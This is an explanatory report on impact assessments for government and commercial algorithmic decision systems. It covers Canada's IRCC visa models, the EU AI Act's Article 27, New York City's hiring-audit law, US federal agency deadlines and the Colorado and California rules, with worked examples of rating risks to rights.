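According to the official documents, the models are decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. The reviewers praised their transparency but suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain. Applicants don't see the trees, and they try to work out the criteria by comparing their results with other people's. One post describes a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal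 letter said his finances were insufficient, and the poster asked other users whether the amount was "not enough".

Applicants also wondered whether their nationality, or a visa from another country, affected how IRCC handled their case. The assessment refers to testing for gender bias but has little about nationality or wealth, a notable gap given that the system has separate models for China, India and everywhere else.

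The third difference concerns time. The assessment rates the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and treats refusals as reversible, since people can apply again. Many of the posts were about time-sensitive events, such as a wedding or a job offer. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth, and worried that a second refusal would hurt their later chances. A new application can reverse the refusal in law, but her parents could still miss the birth. The questionnaire gives officials little room to record this, as only nine of its 65 risk questions take a long written answer.

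The study can't show that the models caused any of these problems. People who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post than people who got a visa quickly, and officers make all the refusals. Applicants may not even know whether the models sorted their case, as New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports. The posts are better evidence of what the questionnaire leaves out. Das and colleagues add that the time saved goes mainly to people with routine applications, who had the least to worry about. A question about who waits longer under the new system would have revealed this.

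### The AI register and the missing assessments

In November 2025 the government published its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. It counted features such as a system's users and developers, and coded the descriptions for what they revealed about data, office procedures and staff judgement. The analysis covers only what departments wrote, so it can't show how well the systems work.

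About 86% of the systems were for government employees, 44% were still in development and 39% in use. The entries tended to describe technical abilities and expected time savings. They rarely explained how staff learn to use a system or what to do when it is wrong, and about a quarter did not specify the data. One border agency tool, SSAName3, flags high-risk travellers using 28 banks of personal information, but its entry has almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

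AI systems used by government employees can still affect other people, such as those SSAName3 flags for border officers. The 86% figure therefore doesn't show that most government AI has little effect on the public, and a system's intended user is a poor guide to whether it needs an impact assessment.

Researchers also could not find Chinook in the register, at least under that name. IRCC has used Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files for officers, and lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. IRCC maintains that it is an Excel-based tool and not AI. That would be a reason to leave it out of an AI register, but not to exempt it from the directive, which covers software that summarises a client's information for an officer. Chinook might still be exempt because of its age, if IRCC has not changed it significantly since April 2020.

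Few of the register's 409 entries show a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count by the Starling Centre at Western University, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools (about 12). IRCC produced a good share of the published assessments. It had seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *Q-1772* (2023).

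Published assessments seem scarce, but these numbers don't measure the rate of compliance. Many registered systems need no assessment because they are still in development, do work such as translation, or belong to an exempt body such as the Canada Revenue Agency. Other systems, such as the rule-based work permit tools, need an assessment even though they are not AI. Finding the missing assessments would require a list of every system that helps make administrative decisions, whatever technology it uses.

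## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

Canada's directive binds only federal institutions. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes a similar duty that also covers some private companies. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court. Deployers have to describe particular risks to particular people, but they don't need to add up a score as Canadian departments do.

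No deployer has to carry out the assessment yet. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted that year delayed it to 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for the same systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

### Which deployers must assess

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including uses in education, hiring, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess any system on this list except those for critical infrastructure. It also requires an assessment from any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

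A city that wanted to repeat Amsterdam's Smart Check experiment after December 2027 would therefore need an assessment. Most private employers would not need one, even though hiring is on the list. If a town council and a supermarket chain buy the same software to screen job applicants, only the council has to assess how it affects applicants' rights, although the supermarket may well screen more people. Article 27 also leaves out AI in medical devices, because the Act classes it as high-risk under a different provision. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

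### Six items and a loan model

Suppose a bank buys a model to score applicants for personal loans and expects 100,000 applications a year. The table lists the six things that Article 27 requires and what this imaginary bank might write:

| Required description | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's process in which it will use the system | The model scores every application, and loan officers refuse applicants below a cut-off unless they see a good reason not to |
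| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | Daily, for three years |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially recent immigrants, who have short credit histories |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | The model may reject immigrants who would have repaid |
| (e) Human oversight | Trained officers can overrule the score and must record why |
| (f) Measures if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the cut-off, and rejected applicants can complain |

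Item (a) brings in much of what Selbst and colleagues wanted, because the bank has to describe its own lending process as well as the model. Item (f) covers only what the bank will do once people suffer harm, and nothing in the list requires a plan to prevent that harm. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, the European Parliament's June 2023 version did require detailed plans for reducing the risks, as well as a description of the specific harms likely to affect marginalised people. Under that version, a deployer that could not produce such a plan would have had to refrain from using the system.

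The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an assessment it has already done, or on one by the developer, which EU law calls the provider. The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six items has changed, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. A deployer could interpret "similar" too broadly, as with the allowance for comparable systems in the European Law Institute's rules.

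The deployer then has to notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and enclose the completed template. A narrow exemption from this step covers systems that an authority has allowed into use early for exceptional reasons such as public security.

### Overlap with other assessments

A bank can't score applicants without personal data, so it will usually have to carry out a data protection impact assessment as well. Under Article 27, if the data protection assessment already meets one of the new requirements, the rights assessment only has to complement it.

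The two overlap a good deal on paper, because the GDPR already requires organisations to consider risks to people's rights in general, but they seem to overlap less in practice. The law professor Alessandro Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises researchers who want EU funding on how to assess their projects. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes his finding that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights, and that their categories obscure the reasoning about those rights. In the loan example, an assessor focused on data protection would ask whether the bank needs each piece of information and keeps it secure. The bank could meet both requirements and still turn away immigrants who would have repaid.

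The developer has its own duty to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A draft European standard, prEN 18228, would set out how to identify and reduce these risks throughout a system's life. The draft explicitly covers risks to vulnerable people, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The developer must also give deployers instructions that cover the known risks, which the deployer must take into account under item (d). So the developer is supposed to handle risks it can foresee for any buyer, and the deployer those that arise from its own staff, customers and procedures.

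### What the article leaves out

Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult anyone. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, suggests that they involve stakeholders. Parliament's version would have directed most deployers to seek input from representatives of the people affected and to allow six weeks for a response. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory process to fill the gap. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, gives participation more weight in its voluntary HUDERIA method, where stakeholder engagement is one of four main parts.

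The bank in the example could therefore complete all six items without speaking to an immigrant. It might know from its records that immigrants have short credit histories, but be unaware that many of them could show years of rent payments if asked.

The article also doesn't require anyone to publish the full assessment. Public authorities must separately register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, a duty that Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists under Article 49(3). Under Annex VIII of the 2024 text, the entry includes the authority's contact details, a link to the developer's entry, and summaries of the findings of the rights assessment and of any data protection assessment. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. A private bank doesn't have to register its use, so a rejected applicant may never see even a summary.

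The article also sets no limit on acceptable risk. Like American environmental law, it imposes only a procedural duty, so a bank could comply by reporting a serious risk of discrimination and describing its complaints procedure, and then use the system. Discrimination law might still stop the bank, and its written admission of the risk could count against it in court.

### The draft template

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has to provide a questionnaire that makes compliance simpler. It wrote a draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission announced the draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027.

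The draft template follows the order of Article 27(1), with questions to guide deployers through each of the six items. An explanatory notice covers which deployers must do an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the developer's. Once the Commission has finalised the template, deployers will have to use it, and they will be able to complete it through an automated online tool. ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 international guidance on AI impact assessments, is voluntary, so a company that already follows it will still have to complete the European form.

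The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and asked volunteers to come forward by 4 December 2026. This is sensible, since people often notice a form's flaws only when they fill it in. The trial would be more informative if the testers also compared their answers, because two banks with similar models should report similar risks.

### How to rate a risk to a right

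Item (d) requires a deployer to identify specific risks, but Article 27 gives no scale for judging how bad they are. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes one. He then led a working group for the Catalan data protection authority that tried the method on real cases. Its members included people from universities, a town council and CaixaBank, a Spanish bank. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, divide the work into three phases:

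1. *Planning and scoping.* The assessor describes the system and its setting, and identifies the people and rights it might affect. If there is clearly no risk to anyone, the assessment ends here.
2. *Risk analysis.* The assessor rates the possible impact on each right separately.
3. *Risk management.* The organisation chooses measures to prevent or reduce the harm, puts them into effect and monitors the results. It then rates the remaining risk.

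The organisation goes back through the phases when the technology or its setting changes.

In the second phase, the assessor rates four factors as low, medium, high or very high. *Probability* is the chance that the harm occurs, and *exposure* is how many of the people concerned it could reach. Together they give the *likelihood*. *Gravity* is how bad the harm would be, and *effort* is how hard it would be for people to overcome it. Together they give the *severity*. The assessor then combines likelihood and severity into an overall impact on the right being assessed. Each of these combinations is read from a table.

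In the bank example, 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants are recent immigrants who would repay a loan. Before launch, the bank runs the model on old applications and uses other lenders' credit records to check how people it had rejected managed their debts. The model wrongly rejects 15% of the immigrants who would repay, compared with 6% of applicants from other groups who would. At 15%, 750 immigrants a year are wrongly rejected, and at 6% it would be 300. The other 450 lose a loan because the model handles short credit histories badly.

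The bank rates the probability of discrimination high, because its own test found discrimination, and the exposure medium. It rates the gravity high, because someone without a loan may be unable to buy a car for work, and the effort medium, because many could borrow elsewhere at a higher price. For data protection, it considers the risk that a clerk in another department learns that somebody has applied, and rates all four parts low.

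The bank then takes two measures. It accepts rent payments as evidence of reliability, which in a second test cuts wrongful rejections of immigrants to 7%, or 350 people. It also promises a fresh decision by another officer within a week to anyone who asks. The table gives the ratings. They are invented, as is the rule for combining them, which takes the level halfway between two ratings and rounds up:

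| | Non-discrimination, before | Non-discrimination, after | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Low | Low |
| Exposure | Medium | Low | Low |
| **Likelihood** | High | Low | Low |
| Gravity | High | High | Low |
| Effort | Medium | Low | Low |
| **Severity** | High | Medium | Low |
| **Overall impact** | High | Medium | Low |

Under this method, the assessor may not merge the columns for different rights. If the bank had averaged its first ratings, high for non-discrimination and low for data protection, it would have got "medium" before it had fixed anything. But handling other people's data carefully does not help someone who loses a loan because of their origin. Mantelero and colleagues give the similar example of a system that has a small effect on data protection and a large one on freedom of expression. They accept that a security specialist can sensibly calculate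 one overall risk for a computer network, but hold that the law requires people to consider each right individually.

Within a single right, however, a low likelihood can offset a grave harm. In the last version of the bank's ratings, wrongful rejection is as serious for the person rejected as before, but the overall impact is lower because fewer people suffer it and they can recover more easily. That is reasonable for a loan but would be harder to defend for a rare error that sent somebody to prison.

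Rating each right separately also doesn't settle the final decision. Suppose the bank could check for discrimination more reliably by recording where every applicant was born. That would reduce the risk to one right but increase the risk to another, and the bank couldn't decide whether to do it from the two ratings alone. Mantelero and colleagues recognise that assessors sometimes need a balancing test. They think AI video surveillance might be proportionate in an area with a lot of crime, despite its effects on privacy and freedom of assembly, but inappropriate in an area with less.

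The Catalan authority presented the method to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025, and later that year Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using it as a reference, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. In October 2026 the authority released free software that takes an organisation through the ratings and recalculates the risk after mitigation. Mantelero's advice to researchers uses the same four levels, but it is not official EU guidance, and the Commission's template does not have to adopt them.

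### Subjective ratings

Critics object that such ratings are subjective, and the loan example supports the objection. The 450 extra rejections are 9% of the immigrants who would repay but only 0.45% of all applicants. An assessor who uses the first figure might rate the exposure medium, while one who uses the second would rate it low. If the second assessor also rates the gravity medium, because other banks exist, then without any change by the bank, the overall impact is medium instead of high.

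Mantelero's method uses words instead of numbers, which avoids a false impression of precision but does not make two assessors more likely to agree. The Catalan authority acknowledges this and warns that its software's results depend on the information and assessments that the organisation enters.

There is still a decent case for rating. Mantelero and colleagues argue that an organisation can't choose suitable measures without first judging the size of the problem, and can't show that they worked without comparing the risk before and after. A regulator can also ask the bank why it called the exposure medium. The bank should therefore write down the figures behind each rating, including the denominator, since these are easier to check than the rating.

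### Whether deployers know enough

Supporters like Article 27 because it puts the duty on the organisation that knows the setting. The developer of the loan model may not know that the bank has many immigrant customers, or that its officers rarely overrule a score. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the assessments a watershed in AI governance but warns that organisations will be tempted to reduce them to a checklist.

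Deployers may know their customers well but often have little idea how the model treats them, and Mantelero thinks the Act does too little to make developers share information with deployers. Local testing does not always solve this. A small lender might have only 60 immigrant applicants a year who would repay. If the model wrongly rejected 15% of them and 6% of everyone else who would repay, the lender could hardly tell the two rates apart, because the margin of error on the 15% would be about 9 percentage points either way. The developer could easily find the problem by pooling results from many lenders. Article 27 would work better for small deployers if developers had to supply error rates for the groups most likely to be affected.

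A broader criticism is that the AI Act is rooted in product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks its product against technical standards before selling it. Mantelero and colleagues think that standards, certification and audits can deal fairly well with safety, but that fundamental rights are much more complicated. Engineers can agree on how quickly a brake should stop a car, but they have no comparable test for whether surveillance of a protest is proportionate, because that depends on where and why it is done. This objection applies more to the developer's duties than to Article 27, which at least requires somebody to look at the actual use.

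It does raise a doubt about the template, though. Mantelero and colleagues argue that no questionnaire can cover every relevant issue, because uses of AI vary so much, and that a layperson can't do the assessment. They offer their own planning questions as an incomplete list for experts to extend. The AI Office has to make compliance simple for deployers, many of whom will not have a human rights lawyer. A form that such a deployer can complete alone will probably miss some risks an expert would find.

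### Duplicated paperwork

Business groups object that the new assessment repeats work businesses already do for data protection. The European Commission has some sympathy with such complaints, and presented its amendments to the AI Act as part of a programme to reduce regulatory burdens.

Combining the two assessments should remove much of the repetition. In DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that covers both, the organisation describes its project only once. The data protection assessment takes up about 40 of the form's 64 pages, and the rights assessment takes up the last five. Page count is a crude measure of the work involved, since a single severity rating might require weeks of testing. But if the bank spends those weeks finding out whom its model wrongly rejects, that work was probably not part of its data protection assessment.

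Sirpa Rautio, the director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, argues that assessing risks to rights is good for business because it creates legal certainty. She welcomes simpler regulation, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights".

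## Who checks assessments, and what happened where they were required

Under most proposals for impact assessments, the organisation that wants to build or use a system writes the assessment. A Canadian department answers the questionnaire about its own system, and a European bank that completes the Article 27 template will describe its own lending. The organisation knows which data it used, what it tested and which alternatives it rejected, and outsiders usually don't, but it also has the most to lose from answering honestly.

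### Why companies can turn the duty into paperwork

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Selbst (2021) argues that regulators need companies' cooperation but can't count on getting it. Lawmakers don't yet know which design choices cause which harms, so they have to write a flexible duty, which a company can then interpret to suit itself.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employment discrimination law was so ambiguous that companies worked out for themselves what compliance meant. They set up human resources offices, appointed diversity officers and held training sessions, often with little effect on discrimination. Their compliance staff talked about exposure to lawsuits, or about diversity as a source of profit. Eventually judges accepted the offices and the training as evidence that a company had obeyed the law. Scholars use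 the term *legal managerialism* for this tendency of organisations to redefine a public goal in terms of their own priorities when they are told to pursue it.

A company can write an inadequate assessment without acting in bad faith. Suppose a team building a hiring tool discovers that its label, past performance reviews, puts women at a disadvantage. Collecting a better label would delay the launch by three months, and a written account of the problem could help someone sue. The team's managers may sincerely conclude that a short statement saying they "considered fairness" is enough. Selbst cites interviews in which people working on AI fairness described it as the ad hoc work of committed individuals, in companies that cared more about shipping products quickly.

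Hiring an outside assessor may not solve the problem. Assessors depend on the industry for their fees, and one known for being strict may get less work.

### Early thought and a record for later policy

Selbst distinguishes two goals of an impact assessment. The first is to make designers think about harm while the system is still easy to change. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that regulators, courts and legislators can learn from it.

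Selbst illustrates the second goal with a company that sold sales leads to car dealers. Researchers spent six months with its data science team. The company wanted to keep dealers as customers, so the team set out to find better leads, then to match leads to dealers, and then to find people who could get a loan. But the team had credit scores only in ranges, which differed between sources, so it ended up predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. Someone who saw only the finished model would not know how a plan to keep dealers happy had turned into a credit test. Selbst wants assessments to let readers reconstruct this kind of history.

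Such a record could also help in court. Without knowing which alternatives an employer tried, a judge can't easily decide whether the employer refused a less discriminatory test. Currently, no regulation gives employers a reason to write this down.

Selbst prefers open questions to Canada's questionnaire. The work permit tools got four points for drawing on several data sources, but the answer doesn't show why the department chose those sources or whether they made the results fairer. An open question would prompt the department to explain its reasons. The answer might also include a fact that nobody thought important until something went wrong.

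Selbst expects the first goal to fail in companies that care only about compliance, since no regulator can force a designer to think hard. The second goal needs fewer willing companies. Those that build hiring tools have similar data and run into similar problems, so if 30 out of 100 explain honestly how they dealt with biased performance reviews, the next honest account will add little. A regulator could use the 30 accounts to write specific rules for all 100. Other companies may also copy the leaders, as often happens within an industry, although Selbst admits it's hard to tell how many will do more than the law requires.

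This argument works only if the companies that cooperate are fairly typical. If they aren't, partial compliance can mislead policymakers. Suppose that 60 of the 100 tools would pass a fairness test and 40 would fail. Half of the companies with a passing tool publish their results, but only one in 20 of the others do. The public then sees 30 passes and two failures, and a legislator might conclude that 94% of hiring tools are fair. Accounts of design choices are probably less distorted than test scores, but companies can also keep quiet about embarrassing reasons for their choices.

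### Six ways to check

Lawmakers can combine several checks, each of which has its own cost:

| Check | What it can fix | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filing with a regulator | An outsider can question the company without revealing its secrets to competitors | The regulator needs expert staff, and may grow too close to the industry |
| Publication | Anyone can find mistakes and compare systems | Companies write vaguely to protect themselves |
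| Independent review | Someone outside the project tests the company's account | Fees and delay, and a reviewer who wants repeat business may be lenient |
| Approval before use | A bad assessment can stop a system before it hurts anyone | Useful systems wait too, and the approving body needs staff for every case |
| Penalties | Ignoring the duty becomes expensive | Companies may do the minimum that avoids a fine |
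| Private lawsuits | People can act when the regulator doesn't | Companies write less down, and a person has to know that software affected the decision |

Selbst thinks private companies will be more candid with a regulator than with the public, and suggests that the regulator could publish what it learns across companies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act similarly has companies file summaries. But without publication, outsiders would struggle to notice if a regulator had become too friendly with the companies it supervises. Selbst would choose whichever arrangement produces better assessments, and does not claim to know which that is.

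He is also wary of relying on a single fine, because a fine for failing to file doesn't improve the quality of what companies file. One alternative is a series of rising penalties, with a maximum severe enough that companies accept the smaller ones. Another is a *penalty default*, an unpleasant result that follows automatically unless the company cooperates. American environmental law has something similar. A full environmental assessment is slow and expensive, but a developer whose plans match practices that regulators have already accepted can file a much shorter one. This encourages developers to adopt those practices.

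### New York City's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results on their websites and notify applicants, or face fines. The law is an imperfect test of Selbst's argument because a bias audit covers much less than an impact assessment. But it was the first law to require such audits of commercial systems, and researchers have studied it closely.

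For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missing.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
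| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants.

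These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

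Employers have this freedom because of how the city defines a covered tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer's decision depends 40% on the score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references. The employer needs an audit, but it wouldn't if it lowered the score's weight to 35%, raised the interview's to 40%, and never let the score overrule a human. The software would give applicants the same scores either way, and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

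The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the 80% rule. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool but did not publish it. Wright and colleagues' evidence is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though it does not prove that they were.

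An employer could have a rational motive for not publishing its results. The fine for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Suppose the employer's lawyers think that publishing a poor ratio carries a 5% chance of a discrimination judgment costing $20 million. Publishing then has an expected cost of $1 million, nearly double the largest annual fine for a single violation. If they also think the chance of being fined is 2%, not publishing has an expected cost of about $11,000. (The fine might be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per job or per applicant.) The city doesn't require a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a bad result complies with the city's law but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under another law.

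Even a published audit can hide a problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its worked example seems to merge data from different jobs, and even different employers. Here is an invented case in which merging matters:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
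| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 0.86 |

Women do worse in each job by a margin large enough to raise legal concerns, but the combined ratio is above 0.8 because more of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

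The law was supposed to give applicants enough information to avoid biased employers. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found neither. None of the audits explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What the auditors of the city found

The number of published audits grew slowly. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, about 16 months after the law took effect. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

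The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but it relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. Wright and colleagues had not heard of any complaint when they published their study. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported significant gaps in enforcement, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). The audit covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper treated the report as a warning to employers.

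New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Researchers could use the study to find out, but they would need data from employers that have published nothing.

City agencies have a similar problem with their own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a later state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools. That is encouraging, but agencies may still have left some out.

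### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

The US federal government set a stricter duty for its own agencies. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, gave them until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for every high-impact AI system or stop using it. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The requirement to stop is, at least formally, a penalty default of the kind Selbst describes.

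One of the safeguards is an impact assessment. According to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), it must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature is a good idea because it makes a particular person answerable. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and the memorandum only encourages agencies to consult people, whereas the previous administration required them to notify the public in plain language. The Department of Labor's assessment form, for example, is known, but its completed assessments do not appear to be public.

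Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very different responses:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported all safeguards in place for its one high-impact system, which removes personal details from records |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 systems in use, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
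| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one system, but its public list showed an unfinished independent review |
| State | Retired one of three systems, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another system |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its high-impact systems in use |
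| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply |

Relabelling isn't always evasion. The two Energy Department systems were Microsoft Copilot products used as general office assistants at a national laboratory, and it's plausible that neither was a principal basis for decisions about anyone. The Veterans Affairs result is the most impressive in scale, but completed entries show only that officials answered the questions, and an outsider can't check whether the 90 assessments are any good.

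Homeland Security's silence is harder to excuse. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces or other biometric data against a database. A partial government shutdown had affected the department for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and the previous administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024.

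Agencies can ask their own chief AI officer to waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Few had done so by April. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Agencies must report waivers to the White House, and an agency that can relabel a system as not high-impact has little need for one.

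The Small Business Administration shows how much depends on whether a system is labelled high-impact. In April it was among the agencies that had identified no such systems. Five months later its inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that the agency had no process for identifying them, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency was paying Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and had left the pilot off its public list. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag somebody's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact systems. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had criticised the agency in May for following the reporting rules inconsistently.

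The inspector general could look inside the organisation and challenge its view that the duty didn't apply, which nobody could do in New York. This is a strong argument for giving some outside body the same power over private deployers. But this kind of review is slow, since the finding came almost six months after the deadline.

Some agencies may lack the staff to comply. Langevin cites the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, which was still developing its procedures even though criminal justice is among the most sensitive uses of AI. The difficulty predates the current memorandum. Langevin points to a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

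### Colorado's change of mind

Colorado went further than New York in 2024, passing the first state law to require impact assessments from private companies across many fields, including hiring, lending, housing and health care. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to the end of June, then replaced it in May 2026, so no company had to complete or file an assessment under it.

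The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The two laws share a good deal, but they intervene at different times:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Tell people about the system and let them contest a bad outcome |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
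| Before a decision | Notice to the person | Notice to the person, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After a refusal | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | A description of the system's role within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

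The 2024 law would have required a company to describe a system's purpose, data, performance and safeguards, and to analyse the risk of discrimination. The attorney general could have demanded the assessment, but the public would have had no right to see it. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns more about the decision in their own case, but nobody has to look for patterns across thousands of decisions. The applicant can correct a wrong income figure but can't discover that the model rejects too many people from the same neighbourhood.

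The law still requires some of the record that Selbst wants. Developers must give deployers a description of the intended uses, the kinds of training data and the known limitations, and both must keep records for three years. Developers and deployers also share liability for discrimination according to their fault. If a company used a product as intended, the developer can't use a contract to pass on the cost of the developer's own discrimination. Vendors therefore have a reason to test their products, although the law doesn't specify how.

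Legislators gave the state's law department only $46,190 for enforcement in the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. Individuals can't sue under the new law, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law. The 60-day grace period expires in 2030 and doesn't protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Business groups had objected to the 2024 law mainly because of its cost to smaller companies and its unclear definitions. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. He worried that different rules in every state would hold back innovation, and objected that the law regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. The second objection concerns the purpose of an impact assessment, which is to find unintended harms. Civil society groups had wanted a stricter law. Consumer Reports, for example,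 supported the 2024 law but wanted legislators to close its loopholes, including exceptions that let companies withhold information as trade secrets.

The companies' objections were predictions about compliance costs. Because of the repeal, nobody can check those predictions, and Colorado offers no evidence about whether assessments would have reduced discrimination.

### California's risk assessments

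California has kept a version of the duty in its privacy rules, which took effect in January 2026. Before a business covered by the state's privacy law starts certain uses of personal data, it must assess the risks to people's privacy and weigh them against the benefits. These uses include selling the data, processing sensitive data, and using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire or lend to them.

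Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026 and continue. They must send their first filings to the state's privacy agency by 1 April 2028. After that, they must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a significant change.

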